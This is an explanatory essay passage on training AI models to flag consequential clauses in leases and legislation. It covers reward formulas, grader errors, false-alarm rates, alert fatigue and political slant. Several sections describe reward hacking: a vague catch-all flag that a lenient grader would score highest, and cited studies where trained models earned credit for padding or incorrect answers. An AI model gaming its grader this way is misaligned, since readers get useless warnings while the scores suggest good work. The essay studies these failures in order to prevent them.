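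Suppose a lease has 100 clauses, of which two are consequential: the sale clause, with a weight of 60, and a repair clause, with a weight of 20. At 20 words per flag, the rewards are:

| Output | Coverage | False flags | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clauses, clearly explained | 1.00 | 0 | 40 | 0.98 |
| Only the sale clause | 0.75 | 0 | 20 | 0.74 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 clauses | 1.00 | 98 | 2,000 | −9.80 |
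| One vague flag that the grader accepts | 1.00 | 0 | 20 | 0.99 |

The vague flag might read, "Check the terms on sale, repairs, insurance, deliveries, signs, late fees, access, subletting, notices and renewal before signing this lease." It is useless to the tenant, but a lenient grader would give it the highest score in the table.

Graders do make this kind of mistake. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the grader's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical questions, the share of newly earned credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

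The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, all of which could occur when grading a summary of a lease. A grader might accept a flag that mentions the 60 days' notice but omits the sale that triggers it. It might treat "the lease covers what happens after a sale" as a mention of the landlord's right to end the lease. Or it might accept any mention of a sale. Separate questions about who can do what, when and with what notice would make all three mistakes less likely.

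A better grader can't fix an incomplete checklist. The judges in the medical test preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklists, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 2.91 lower on conciseness. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded including something, so training did little to discourage errors or padding.

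The penalty for false alarms creates the opposite temptation, to stay silent. If *p* is the chance that a clause is consequential and *v* is its share of the coverage score, a 20-word flag is worth including only if:

p × v > (1 − p) × 0.1 + 0.01

For the repair clause, *v* is 0.25, so the model gains from flagging it whenever *p* is above 31%. If the penalty for a false flag were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the threshold would rise to 68%, and the model could fail to flag a clause that is more likely than not to matter. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found a similar trade-off between precision and coverage. Rewarding only one of them improved it and lowered the other, while rewarding their harmonic mean gave a better balance.

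A length penalty encourages a model to cut conditions and exceptions. For example, "The landlord can end the lease" is shorter than the full explanation but omits when the landlord can do so. A length penalty alone is also not enough. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trained a small model to summarize another model's reasoning, and a version trained with only the length penalty did not match the improvement from the full reward.

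Rewarding length is far worse. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately rewarded Qwen3-8B for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because it stopped giving an answer in the required format. Its responses grew to the 256-token limit, and the answer had to come last, so the limit probably cut off many answers. A summarizer that puts its warnings last could lose them in the same way, which is a good reason to put flags first.

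The reward above also needs a term for faithfulness, since it does not penalize errors in the rest of the summary. *MaxIM* (2026) removed the consistency term from a reward for informative summaries, and contradictions in one set of conversations rose from 4.27% to 6.48%.

Developers should measure progress with a grader that isn't used in training. In Topollai and colleagues' work, reinforcement learning raised the share of rewritten clauses rated acceptable from 67.5% to 81.9%, but the classifier that rated them also supplied the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used a separate test. Their medical model, trained with a weak grader, scored highest on that test at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. If the training documents contain planted clauses, some of those clauses should be harmless, because otherwise the model may learn to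 flag whatever looks inserted.

### When most warnings are wrong

Consequential clauses are rare, so even an accurate flagger produces many false alarms. Take a contract with 100 clauses, two of them consequential, and a flagger that catches 90% of consequential clauses and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

true flags = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

false flags = 98 × 0.05 = 4.9

share of flags that are right = 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 4.9) ≈ 27%

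The same flagger would still produce five warnings in a contract with no consequential clauses. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8% for half the flags in the first contract to be right.

The next table applies the same calculation to Tsai and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on shopping terms:

| What the model had | True flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
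| A definition | 1.5 | 57.4 | 2% |
| A list of 22 types | 1.9 | 33.7 | 5% |
| Extra training | 1.8 | 2.3 | 45% |

False alarms would probably be rarer on ordinary clauses, as they were when Tsai and colleagues ran their system on whole websites. But in this comparison, training helped by removing most of the false alarms, since the list already caught nearly every unfavorable term.

A second check can also remove false flags. If it kept 90% of the true flags and 20% of the false ones, the flagger in the first example would produce 1.6 true flags and 1.0 false flags, so 62% would be right. But it would catch only 81% of consequential clauses instead of 90%. The gain would probably be smaller if both checks used similar models.

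The best evidence on how people respond to too many warnings comes from medicine. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. Many of the overrides may have been justified, and a tenant who reads one list of flags is in a different position from a doctor who sees alerts all day. Even so, anyone designing a model to flag clauses should assume that each extra warning makes readers pay less attention to the others.

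The order of the flags therefore matters. If the order is random, a reader who stops after three of the 6.7 flags in the first example will see an average of only 0.8 true ones. Ranking the flags by likely harm should raise that number, and a limit of three to five flags keeps the list readable. The rest can go on a separate page.

The wording of a flag also matters. One reviewer liked that ContractNerd's labels gave a "quick judgment without too much reading required", while others preferred goHeather's explanations of what a clause would mean for the tenant. A flag that briefly states the clause's effect and then quotes the clause serves both preferences.

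### Who decides what matters in a bill?

A tenant can tell a flagging model what they care about, but a bill affects everyone, and choosing five provisions out of hundreds is a political judgment. One legislator might want to see the AI moratorium first, another the suspended staffing rule for nursing homes, and a third the tax on gun silencers. If a legislature's official tool made that choice, it would influence what members debate.

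The objection is stronger if every office uses the same tool. Corbo discusses *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many institutions rely on one system and so make the same mistakes, even if that system is more accurate than any alternative. Staff who read a bill separately will at least miss different things. Models may also share a political slant, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found when they measured which arguments eight models emphasized.

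One reply is to offer several named standpoints, as AI-Voyager does with its lenses. A model could flag a bill's clauses separately for a state official, a taxpayer, a regulated company and someone who receives a federal benefit. Somebody still has to choose the standpoints, so users should be able to write their own. A legislator who cares about states' rights could ask for every provision that takes a power away from states, and that request would have covered the moratorium.

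Another reply is to publish the criteria. A legislature could decide to flag any provision that removes a power from another level of government, lasts more than five years, or falls outside the bill's main subject. People could then dispute the rules in public, before anyone knows which party's bill they will affect. Shan and Shao point out that the wording of a rubric affects how a model applies it. The rules therefore have to be specific, because a criterion such as "significant effect on states" would leave the political judgment to the model. But specific rules are easier to evade, since a drafter who knows about the five-year limit can write a ban that lasts four years and eleven months.

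Links to the text let readers check whether a flag describes its provision fairly. The tool should also publish its full ranked list of provisions, so that readers can see which ones it did not flag. Flags should describe a provision's effects without judging them. "States could not enforce AI laws for ten years" is useful to both supporters and opponents of the moratorium, while "strips states of their power to protect residents" takes a side.

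Researchers can test a tool for political slant by giving it pairs of bills that differ only in the sponsor's party or in which side a provision favors, then comparing how often it flags the provision in each version. If the tool flagged limits on state AI laws more often than equally broad limits on state gun laws, its users would need to know.

None of these replies makes the selection neutral, but a 300-word summary with no flags isn't neutral either, because it leaves out nearly everything in the bill without giving its criteria or a list of what it dropped. A nonpartisan office such as CRS could reasonably apply published criteria to every provision and let each member's office do its own ranking.
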